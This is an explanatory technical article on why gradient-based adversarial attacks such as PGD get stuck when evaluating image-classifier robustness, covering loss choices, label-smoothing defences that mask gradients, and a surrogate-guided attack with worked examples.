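# Escaping local optima in gradient-based adversarial attacks

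## How a gradient-based attack works and where it gets stuck

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, returns a score for each class in a fixed list, and gives the class with the highest score as its answer. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change their answer. An adversarial example is an input changed within an allowed budget so that the classifier gives a wrong label. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the most that any single pixel value may change, usually 8/255 when pixel values range from 0 to 1.

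People who test classifiers want to know what share of pictures a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Checking this exactly is computationally intractable in general, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). Testers instead run an attack, an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example near each picture, and report the robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly. This figure is an upper bound on the true share, because a picture counts as safe if the search misses its adversarial examples.

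Such misses have been common. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 classifiers from recent defence papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

Most attacks follow the gradient of some function uphill. This search can stop at a poor local optimum, where no small step raises the function even though a better point exists within the perturbation budget. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to get past such points by guiding the search with an auxiliary model, a trained component outside the classifier under attack. The auxiliary model might be a second network, a set of extra classifiers on hidden layers, or a learned optimiser. Whether its guidance is useful depends on why the search fails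 without it.

### Projected gradient descent

Write $f$ for the target model (the classifier under attack), $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct label and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits, the raw class scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

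The attacker cares about whether the label is right or wrong, but that quantity jumps between two values and is flat everywhere else, so it has no useful gradient. The attack objective $L$ is a smoother substitute that tends to grow as the classifier gets closer to an error.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this maximisation as the inner half of a training problem. The attacker picks the worst $\delta$ for each picture, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights so that even the worst $\delta$ does little damage. This is adversarial training, and a network that has gone through it is much harder to attack. For the inner half they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which has been the standard attack ever since:

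$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(f(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\right).$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether raising its value would raise $L$. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same step $\alpha$ in that direction. When the budget limits the largest single change, this is the steepest move available. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips every entry of $\delta$ back into $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, and a further clip keeps the picture within the valid range of pixel values. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD climbs $L$, which is the same as descending $-L$. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 to train their network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

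The search can start at the original picture, $\delta = 0$, or at a random point within the budget. Random starts allow random restarts, in which the attacker reruns the procedure from a new point and keeps the best result.

### Three objectives

The default choice for $L$ is the cross-entropy, the same loss that trains most classifiers. With $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the probability of class $i$,

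$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} .$$

Its gradient explains a good deal of what follows. Croce and Hein write it as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

Since the probabilities sum to one, this equals $\sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$. Each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. A class that is currently unlikely barely affects the overall direction, even if a few steps toward that class would make the model predict it.

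The margin objective, which Carlini and Wagner arrived at after comparing seven candidates in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), drops the probabilities altogether:

$$\mathrm{Margin} = -z_y + \max_{i \ne y} z_i .$$

It is positive exactly when the label is wrong. One drawback is its dependence on scale. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged and yet changes the margin, so in principle an extreme rescaling could still spoil the gradients. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

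$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}} ,$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to all logits or multiplying them by a positive one leaves the DLR as it was. It lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and turns positive when the label is wrong.

The choice of loss affects the attack's strength. On the models that Croce and Hein tested in the maximum norm, the same search procedure left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with the DLR. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds the margin the most reliable of the three on average, but cross-entropy does better on some models.

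Croce and Hein's answer was to stop choosing. Their AutoAttack, now a standard yardstick, runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any one of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, for 100 steps from a single start;
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR, which pushes towards one named wrong class at a time, for nine classes;
- the targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine classes;
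- Square Attack, a random search that reads only the classifier's scores and uses no gradient, with 5,000 queries.

### A trap in one dimension

A gradient search can go wrong even on a made-up classifier with three classes and a single input value. Let the perturbation $d$ lie in $[-1, 1]$. The true class always scores 0, class 2 scores $-2 + 1.5d$ and class 3 scores $-3 - 3.2d$. Increasing $d$ raises the score of class 2, while decreasing it raises the score of class 3 more than twice as fast.

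| $d$ | Class 2 | Class 3 | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.05 | wrong (class 3) |
| 0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.17 | −2.0 | −0.67 | correct |
| 1 | −0.5 | −6.2 | 0.48 | −0.5 | −0.08 | correct |

At $d = 0$, class 2 has probability 0.114 and class 3 has 0.042. Their contributions to the cross-entropy gradient are $0.114 \times 1.5 = 0.171$ and $0.042 \times (-3.2) = -0.134$. The sum is slightly positive, so PGD steps right. Each step makes class 2 more likely and class 3 less likely, so the gradient grows. At $d = 1$ the gradient still points right, but the projection returns each further step to 1, so PGD stays there. The cross-entropy has risen from 0.17 to 0.48, and the predicted label is still correct. At the other end of the interval, the cross-entropy is 0.81 and the predicted label is wrong.

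Taking more steps or smaller ones would not help, but a different start might. The cross-entropy is lowest at about $d = -0.05$. With small steps, every start to the left of that point ends at −1 and every start to the right ends at 1, so a single uniform random start fails about 53% of the time. Five independent starts all fail only about 4% of the time, but that low rate may not carry over from this one-dimensional example to a real picture, which has thousands of dimensions.

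Switching the objective to the margin or the DLR makes the attack worse here. Among the wrong classes, the margin uses only the strongest, which is class 2 for every $d$ above about −0.21, and a search that starts anywhere in that range moves right. A random start then fails about 61% of the time. The slope of the DLR changes sign at the same point. Targeting class 3 works, because maximising $z_3 - z_1$ gives a slope of −3.2 everywhere, so the search moves from $d = 0$, or any other start, straight to the adversarial example at −1.

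Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a very similar picture to motivate an attack that targets each wrong class in turn. To check how often the trap occurs by chance, they drew a million random three-class linear classifiers of one input and gave PGD two restarts on each. PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. With more classes, PGD also succeeded less often when fewer wrong classes were within reach. This is a problem for testing defences, because a good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach.

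For a linear model, the cross-entropy and the margin are both convex, so their maxima are at the edge of the budget, and the starting point determines which one the search reaches. The difference between two logits is linear, so the starting point doesn't matter. Gowal and colleagues used this to prove that targeting every wrong class always finds the best point if the model is linear over the whole budget. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases in which the ordinary margin attack does better. Targeting also takes one run per class, and Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, object that it scales badly to datasets with many classes.

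### Five reasons for a miss

An attack can miss an existing adversarial example in at least five ways, and getting stuck in a poor local optimum is only one of them. They should be kept separate because a fix for one often does nothing for another. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, with a somewhat different list of six failures grouped by the part of the attack that breaks down.

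A search can have an accurate gradient and a sensible objective and still converge to a poor local optimum. Some training methods create many such optima. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied defences that regularise the logits during training. They plotted the cross-entropy on random two-dimensional slices around test pictures and found that the surfaces could contain many local maxima. For a network trained with one of these methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they also ran PGD 10,000 times on single pictures and drew histograms of the final values. On some pictures, the search reached an adversarial example only from a lucky start.

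An attack can also get stuck because the gradient is missing or misleading, a property of the model that researchers call gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it. A layer that has no derivative or is numerically unstable "shatters" the gradient, so that it does not exist or is wrong. Randomness inside the defence makes the gradient noisy. Defences that repeatedly feed a network's output back in as input behave like one extremely deep network, whose gradients vanish or explode.

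A gradient can also vanish without any trick in the architecture. If the true class has a probability very close to 1, the weights $p_i$ of the other classes in the cross-entropy gradient are close to 0. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient is harmless until the computer rounds it to exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the true logit exceeds the others by roughly 100. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change its predictions. On the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD had almost no effect. After rescaling, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. In their main results, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left this model at 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on clean images, while the full AutoAttack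 reduced it to 40.22%.

Objectives on the raw logits mostly avoid this problem. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) argues that this is because logits change roughly linearly with the input, while the cross-entropy can change exponentially. Croce and Hein report an even starker difference on one CIFAR-10 defence, where Auto-PGD left 89.48% accuracy with the cross-entropy and 0.49% with the DLR. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages overconfident outputs, causes related difficulties for PGD.

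Sometimes the objective does not match misclassification, so the search may find the true maximum of $L$ and still return a correctly labelled picture. Cross-entropy measures only how unlikely the true class has become. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ means that the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must be ahead of it. A cross-entropy below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the true class has more than half, so the label must be correct. Between those values, the label depends on whether one rival has gained enough of the lost probability to win or the probability has spread thinly over all nine. *SDM* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) shows two perturbed versions of one picture, of which only the version with the lower cross-entropy fools the model. The margin avoids this problem because its maximum is positive whenever an adversarial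 example exists, but the search can still get stuck before reaching that maximum, as the one-dimensional example shows.

An attack can fail simply because it takes too few steps, and this has undermined real evaluations. Pintor and colleagues point to two published defences whose developers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Whether a given number of steps is enough also depends on their size. Mosbach and colleagues found that the common default for MNIST was 40 steps of size 2.55 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with a budget of 76.5. Forty such steps cover a distance of 102, so a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range cannot reach the other end, 153 away. With 200 steps of size 50, still from a single start, the accuracy of one logit-regularised network fell from 70.6% to 39.0%. The number of steps needed also varies greatly with the model. On an undefended ImageNet classifier,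 Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps per picture, but they also report that some pictures take thousands.

A search that is cycling makes no progress, although it can look like it is progressing slowly. With a fixed step and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one, so a search that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop for ever. Doldo and colleagues often saw this at the edge of the budget. The gradient pushes the search outward, the projection pushes it back, and the search repeatedly overshoots the best point in alternating directions along the edge. If the adversarial examples lie in a strip narrower than one step, the search can jump across the strip on every pass. However, a cycle doesn't prove that the search missed an adversarial example, because PGD also typically cycles on images that are robust. Doldo and colleagues detect cycles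 to end hopeless runs early. Auto-PGD shortens its steps when progress stalls, which is one way to break out of a cycle.

In practice the categories overlap. Mosbach and colleagues regard the bumpy surfaces of their logit-regularised networks as a case of gradient masking, although the search stops at an ordinary local maximum. A sixth possibility has nothing to do with optimisation. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

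### What many restarts can and cannot show

Mądry and colleagues tested whether different starts end at very different loss values, as one would expect if poor local optima were a serious problem. For five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points within the budget and ran it until the cross-entropy stopped rising. The final points lay about as far apart as random points do, so the runs had reached many distinct maxima. But the loss values at those maxima were tightly bunched, with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find significantly better points than PGD, which they called a "universal" adversary among such methods.

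This result is evidence against the idea that PGD usually ends at a poor point, but it doesn't show that any run found the best one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much larger values might exist.

Random restarts can only discover regions that random starts hit. Suppose a successful run needs twenty particular pixel values to begin in the correct half of their range. A uniform start meets that condition with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and 100,000 starts would all miss it about 91% of the time. The histogram would then look as narrow as if the better maximum did not exist. Twenty is a small fraction of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. All the restarts also climb the same objective, so they share its weaknesses. Where the cross-entropy lies between $\ln 2$ and $\ln 10$, the model can misclassify one input and correctly classify another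 with nearly the same loss, so even a very narrow spread does not settle whether the attack could cause an error.

The accuracy figures in the same paper give some evidence of this. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 100 steps of PGD from one start left 91.8% accuracy, and 20 restarts reduced that to 89.3%. The starting point therefore decided the outcome for about one picture in forty. Mosbach and colleagues trained a similar network and tried many more starts. On 1,000 test pictures, its accuracy fell from 92.7% with one start to 88.0% with 10,000.

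Later attacks on the networks that Mądry's group released give some idea of how many adversarial examples PGD had missed. On the MNIST network, Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 90.57% with a single run of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and to 88.56% with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with well-tuned PGD, but it took 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps. On the CIFAR-10 network, they found that extra restarts soon stopped helping. Accuracy was 44.51% after 180 restarts of tuned PGD and 44.05% when they divided the same amount of computation among attacks targeting each of the nine wrong classes. The difference is only about 46 images in 10,000, but more ordinary restarts did not close it, and a single run per wrong class beat hundreds of them.

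So the conjecture was nearly right for adversarially trained networks, to within a few percentage points on MNIST and about half a point on CIFAR-10 once the tester had tuned PGD properly. The restart experiment does not show that the same is true of networks trained in other ways. On the other logit-regularised MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues attacked, one carefully tuned run of PGD reduced accuracy to 29.1%, while 10,000 restarts reduced it to 4.1%.

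## Label-smoothed defences on which PGD stalls

A small change to the training labels is enough to make a network look far more robust under PGD than it is. The label of a training picture normally puts all the probability on the true class. Label smoothing moves a share $s$ of it to the other classes, so that with $K$ classes the target becomes

$$\hat y_i = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{for the true class,} \\ s/(K-1) & \text{for every other class.} \end{cases}$$

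With ten classes and $s = 0.75$, the true class keeps a quarter of the probability and each of the others gets a twelfth.

Label smoothing began as a way to reduce overconfidence and overfitting. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) claimed that it also makes networks more robust to several gradient-based attacks. Fu, Chen and colleagues doubted this after trying stronger attacks (*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, 2020). They trained a network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, using labels so smooth that the true class kept only 19% of the probability. The network kept 74.83% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.24% for a network trained with Mądry's adversarial training. The label-smoothed network's accuracy fell to 0.15% under an attack that picks its starting points by pushing the logits in varied directions.

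In the same experiments, Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy to 6.86% using plain cross-entropy, the loss on which PGD had stalled, so the loss alone does not explain the stall. Auto-PGD starts with much larger steps, which Fu and colleagues think help it escape a misleading local direction.

Smoothing also changes the scale of the logits. With hard labels, the training loss keeps falling as the true class's logit pulls away from the rest. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when that logit exceeds every other by $\ln\frac{(1-s)(K-1)}{s}$. This gap is about 1.10 for $s = 0.75$ and 0.75 for the network above. Fu and colleagues measured logits between about −5 and 15 with hard labels and between −0.08 and 0.7 with their heaviest smoothing, which fits the formula well. But a narrow range of logits should not stop PGD by itself, because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the problem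 must be in the gradient's direction.

### Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup

Two well-known defences combine smoothed labels with a form of adversarial training. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, wanted to avoid label leaking, where the perturbation depends so strongly on the label that the network can predict the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture. Their method therefore perturbs training pictures without using labels. It takes a batch of clean pictures $x_i$ and perturbed pictures $x'_j$ and measures how far apart the two sets are:

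$$\mathcal{D} = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\bigl(1 - \cos(z(x_i), z(x'_j))\bigr).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the vector of logits, and $T_{ij}$ is the weight that the matching assigns to the pair $(i, j)$. Each row and column of $T$ must sum to a fixed total, so every picture is included in the matching. This is an optimal transport distance, the lowest cost of turning one set into the other. The trainer starts each picture at a random point within the budget, moves it by $\varepsilon$ along the sign of the gradient of $\mathcal{D}$, clips it back into the budget, and updates the network on the result. Only the network update uses labels, which are smoothed.

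Adversarial Vertex Mixup addresses a different problem, the large gap between robustness on training pictures and on test pictures. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, attribute the gap to overfitting and use soft labels to limit it. (The same three researchers and a colleague returned to overfitting in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which reports that adversarial training fits hard pictures only by memorising their labels.) For each picture, their method computes an ordinary adversarial perturbation $\delta$ and extends it by a factor $\gamma \ge 1$ to a point they call the adversarial vertex, $x + \gamma\delta$. It then draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and trains on a blend:

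$$\hat x = u\,x + (1-u)(x + \gamma\delta), \qquad \hat y = u\,\hat y^{(1)} + (1-u)\,\hat y^{(2)},$$

where $\hat y^{(1)}$ and $\hat y^{(2)}$ are two versions of the same label with different amounts of smoothing. With $\gamma = 2$, for example, the training pictures are spread evenly between the original and a point twice as far away as the adversarial example.

Both defences keep high accuracy under PGD. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports 70.5% for Feature Scattering and 72.1% for Adversarial Vertex Mixup on CIFAR-10 after 20 steps. A network trained by Mądry's method with $s = 0.5$, the amount of smoothing the paper lists for Feature Scattering, kept 47.5%.

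### Mask-AT, a procedure built to mislead

To test whether smoothing could be responsible, Naseer and colleagues designed a training procedure that they expected to produce misleading robustness. They call it Mask-AT. For each batch of pictures, it works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise to every pixel, up to $\eta$ times the perturbation budget.
2. Take one step along the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, an attack known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).
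3. Clip the result back into the budget around the original picture.
4. Update the network on the clipped pictures with smoothed labels.

With $\eta = 6$, most of the perturbation is random. If the gradient step has the usual length $\varepsilon$, any pixel whose noise exceeds $2\varepsilon$ in magnitude ends at the same edge of the budget whichever way the step goes. This happens for two thirds of the pixels, so the gradient influences only the remaining third.

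They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20 PGD steps of size 2/255. Without label smoothing, larger noise raised accuracy on clean images and lowered it under PGD, as expected if the training images were becoming less adversarial. With $\eta$ fixed at 6, increasing the smoothing to $s = 0.75$ raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%, while accuracy on clean images stayed high. Most of this effect disappeared when they replaced the single gradient step in training with a 10-step attack.

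### The flaw in Proposition 1

The paper also argues theoretically, in Proposition 1, that smoothed labels weaken the gradients that update the network, so the network learns a loss surface that is smooth near the training images and deprives an attacker of useful gradients.

The proof compares the gradients of the training loss with respect to the logits, which are $p_i - y_i$ for hard labels and $p_i - \hat y_i$ for smoothed ones. The proposition states that the smoothed gradient is smaller for every class. This is correct for a wrong class, because $\hat y_i$ is positive and $y_i$ is zero. For the true class the inequality is reversed, since $p_y - (1-s)$ is larger than $p_y - 1$ by $s$. The inequality cannot hold for all classes, because both sets of gradients sum to zero.

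Perhaps the proposition was meant to be about magnitudes. In that case it holds only some of the time. The true class's gradient shrinks in magnitude when

$$p_y < 1 - \frac{s}{2},$$

and a wrong class's gradient shrinks when $p_i > \frac{s}{2(K-1)}$. For ten classes and $s = 0.75$, the thresholds are 0.625 and about 0.042. An untrained network that gives every class 0.1 meets both conditions, and smoothing cuts the true class's gradient from 0.9 to 0.15 in magnitude. At $p_y = 0.99$ the effect reverses. The hard label gives a gradient of −0.01 and the smoothed label gives +0.74, which pushes the network's confidence back down.

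A more serious problem is that the attack does not use these gradients. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, while PGD differentiates it with respect to the pixels, normally using the hard label. The attacker's gradient multiplies the true class's term, $\nabla_x z_y$, by $p_y - 1$. This factor is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$ for a network that matches its smoothed targets exactly at $s = 0.75$, and −0.001 for a network trained on hard labels that gives the true class 0.999. This factor therefore gives the attacker a stronger signal on the smoothed network. If smoothing masks the gradient, it does so through $\nabla_x z_i$, the way each logit responds to the pixels, which the proof does not address.

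The Mask-AT experiment doesn't depend on the proposition. It varied the smoothing and kept the network, noise and attack the same, so smoothing caused the rise in accuracy under PGD, at least in combination with single-step training. Only a stronger attack can show that this robustness is false. On a larger network trained with Mask-AT, accuracy was 74.5% under PGD but less than 30% under the guided attack from the same paper. Extending the result to Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup is still an argument by analogy, because those methods perturb their training images differently.

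### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, isolated the effect of smoothing differently, by training the same architecture with and without it, using a smoothing parameter of 0.5. They compared PGD with their own attack, which optimises the two terms of the margin separately before combining them. The table shows their CIFAR-10 accuracies beside those of Fu and colleagues, whose stronger attack uses varied starting points.

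| Training | PGD, hard labels | PGD, smoothed labels | Stronger attack, smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, heavy smoothing (Fu) | 0% | 75.10% | 0.15% |
| Ordinary, moderate smoothing (Ma) | 0% | 10.86% | 0% |
| Adversarial, with PGD (Ma) | 45.32% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

In ordinary training, almost all the robustness that smoothing appeared to add was false. In adversarial training with PGD, smoothing added about six points, which also disappeared under the stronger attack. This agrees with the finding that multi-step training removes most of the effect in Mask-AT. The two figures for ordinary training differ partly because Ma and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, while Fu's group ran it for 20 steps from one start.

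Ma and colleagues explain the stall through the margin objective, whose gradient is the sum of a direction that raises the strongest rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. Suppose that raising some pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of 5 and the rival's at a rate of 1. The margin grows at a rate of 4, so the attack raises the pixel even though this lowers the rival's logit. If the true logit soon levels off, the search ends at a correctly labelled point, and the adversarial example may lie in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients. They think smoothing causes it by pushing the logits of the wrong classes towards a common value, which leaves them with small gradients.

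The measure of imbalance uses only the pixels where the two terms point in opposite directions, split into two groups by which term is larger. It sums the absolute values of the combined gradient in each group and divides the larger sum by the smaller. Label smoothing raised this ratio, especially in ordinary training. However, the ratio is a poor guide to robustness. One defence had a higher ratio than two others but was 11 and 34 percentage points more robust than them.

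Attacks on a single term of the margin give more direct evidence. On Feature Scattering and three other defences with high imbalance, PGD succeeded more often when it raised only the rival class's logit than when it used the whole margin. The reverse was true on a network with standard adversarial training. For one image, the margin was flat in the direction that lowers the true class's logit but rose steeply in the opposite direction, so the attack could succeed by first raising that logit.

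Restarts hardly help. On 1,000 test images, 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered Feature Scattering's accuracy from 68.64% to 64.10%, whereas the attack on separate terms left 42.16% on the full test set. Larger steps do not help PGD here either. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left 64.2%, although it had almost completely broken Fu's network. Fu and colleagues consider imbalance too broad an explanation for label smoothing, but concede they did not find the underlying cause.

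### Why the usual checks miss the problem

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs of gradient masking, which many developers of defences have since used as a test. Ma and colleagues checked for all five in Feature Scattering, which kept 68.64% accuracy under ordinary PGD.

| Warning sign | Result on Feature Scattering |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | Absent: one step left 77.40% |
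| An attack without access to the network's gradients beats one that has it | Absent: examples transferred from an ordinary network left 88.89%, a gradient-free attack 71.80% |
| An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures | Absent: it left 0% |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD fails | Absent: 100,000 samples on each of 1,000 pictures found none |
| A larger budget does not help the attack | Absent: success rose to 100% |

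These signs appear when a gradient is so bad that following it achieves little. On Feature Scattering, PGD makes progress before stopping at a poor optimum, so it still beats weak alternatives. One such alternative is to use perturbations from an ordinary network, which have little effect on adversarially trained networks in general. SPSA, the gradient-free attack, estimates the gradient by probing the network at many nearby points, so its estimate has the same imbalance. When Ma and colleagues used SPSA to optimise their separate terms, its success rate rose from 28.2% to 45.6%.

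The result of the second check can depend on which attacks are compared. Naseer and colleagues write that defences of this kind "generally pass" the checks, but in their own results the gradient-free Square Attack left Feature Scattering with 59.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 64.2% left by Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. The gap was much wider on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at 24.7% against 44.8%. Both gaps are warning signs, but they disappear when Square Attack is compared with Auto-PGD on the DLR, which left 48.9% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100. Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, also based their test for masking on attacks without gradient access, and report that the measured performance of some false defences fell by up to 32%.

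PGD stalling is easier to detect when label smoothing is used without adversarial training. On Fu's network, accuracy was 67.17% after a single step but 74.83% after 20 steps, and PGD examples transferred from an ordinary network reduced it to 8.15%.

The 2018 paper warned that its list of checks might not cover every case, and label smoothing is not the only exception. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined a defence that adds random noise inside the network and passes all five checks. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. They recommend adding this averaged attack to the checklist. Averaging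 would not expose a label-smoothed network, because its gradient is the same each time it is computed.

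## The Guided Projected Gradient Attack: steering by a second network

PGD on a label-smoothed network usually has a gradient to follow, but the gradient often leads to a point that the network still classifies correctly. Naseer and colleagues try to improve the direction by using a second network at every step. Their Guided Projected Gradient Attack (G-PGA) keeps PGD's update rule but replaces the attack objective with one that also depends on a surrogate model $h$, a separately trained classifier for the same classes. They designed it to work without random restarts, long runs or a search for the best step size.

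### The match-and-deceive loss

Write $x' = x + \delta$ for the perturbed picture, and let $f(x)$, $f(x')$ and $h(x')$ stand for the logits that each network gives for the picture in brackets. The first part of the objective compares the directions of these three vectors using cosines. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point opposite ways, whatever their lengths. With

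$$c_h = \cos(f(x'), h(x')), \qquad c_0 = \cos(f(x'), f(x)),$$

the contrastive directional loss is

$$D = -\log \frac{e^{c_h}}{e^{c_h} + e^{c_0}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_h}\right).$$

The attack minimizes $D$ to turn the target's logits towards the surrogate's current output and away from the target's own output on the clean picture. Since both cosines lie between −1 and 1, the exponent lies between −2 and 2, and $D$ lies between $\log(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$ and $\log(1+e^{2}) \approx 2.13$. It equals $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when $f(x')$ is equally aligned with both outputs.

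The second part is a cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

$$R = \mathrm{CE}\left(\frac{f(x')}{\|f(x')\|_2} \odot h(x'),\; y\right).$$

The attack divides the target's logit vector by its length, then multiplies it, class by class, by the surrogate's logits. A wrong class has a large product if both networks give it a large positive logit. Raising $R$ lowers the true class's product relative to those of the other classes.

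The attack maximises the difference, $R - D$, which Naseer and colleagues call the "match and deceive" loss. Lowering $D$ does the matching and raising $R$ does the deceiving. The full procedure is short:

1. Run $f$ on the original picture and store the logits $f(x)$.
2. Choose a starting point $x'$ within the perturbation budget.
3. Run both networks on $x'$ and compute $R - D$.
4. Compute the gradient of $R - D$ with respect to the pixels, move every pixel one step along the sign of its entry, and clip the result back into the budget.
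5. Repeat from step 3 until the steps run out, then check whether $f$ mislabels the picture.

Both $f(x')$ and $h(x')$ change with the pixels, so the gradient of the formula in step 4 passes through both networks. If the search starts exactly at the original picture, $c_0$ is at its maximum of 1, where its gradient is zero, so the $c_0$ term does not push $f(x')$ away from $f(x)$ in the first step.

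### A worked example

In a three-class example, class 1 is the true class. The target's logits are (4, 1, 0) on the clean picture and (3, 2, 0) on the perturbed one, so the target still predicts class 1. The surrogate's logits on the perturbed picture are (1, 3, 0), so it already predicts class 2.

The cosine between the target's two outputs is $c_0 = 14/\sqrt{17 \times 13} \approx 0.94$. The cosine between the target's output and the surrogate's is $c_h = 9/\sqrt{13 \times 10} \approx 0.79$. The target's output is still closer to where it started than to the surrogate's output, and $D = \log(1 + e^{0.15}) \approx 0.77$.

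For the second part, (3, 2, 0) has length 3.61, so dividing the vector by its length and multiplying by the surrogate's logits gives (0.83, 1.66, 0). Class 2 now has the highest score, and $R \approx 1.32$. The total is $1.32 - 0.77 \approx 0.55$. The ordinary cross-entropy of the target at the same point is 0.35.

The values 0.55 and 0.35 are not directly comparable because the two objectives have different scales, so it is more useful to compare how fast each objective changes with the target's logits. The cross-entropy rises by 0.26 per unit of the logit for class 2, the rival class, and falls by 0.29 per unit of the logit for class 1, the true class. The match-and-deceive loss rises by 0.57 and falls by 0.38, and $D$ contributes about a fifth of these amounts. For each unit it pushes the true class down, the match-and-deceive loss therefore pushes the rival class up by 1.5 units, compared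 with 0.88 for the cross-entropy.

This shift is in a helpful direction against the defences with imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues studied, where PGD did better when it raised only the rival's logit. But it depends on the surrogate already favouring the rival.

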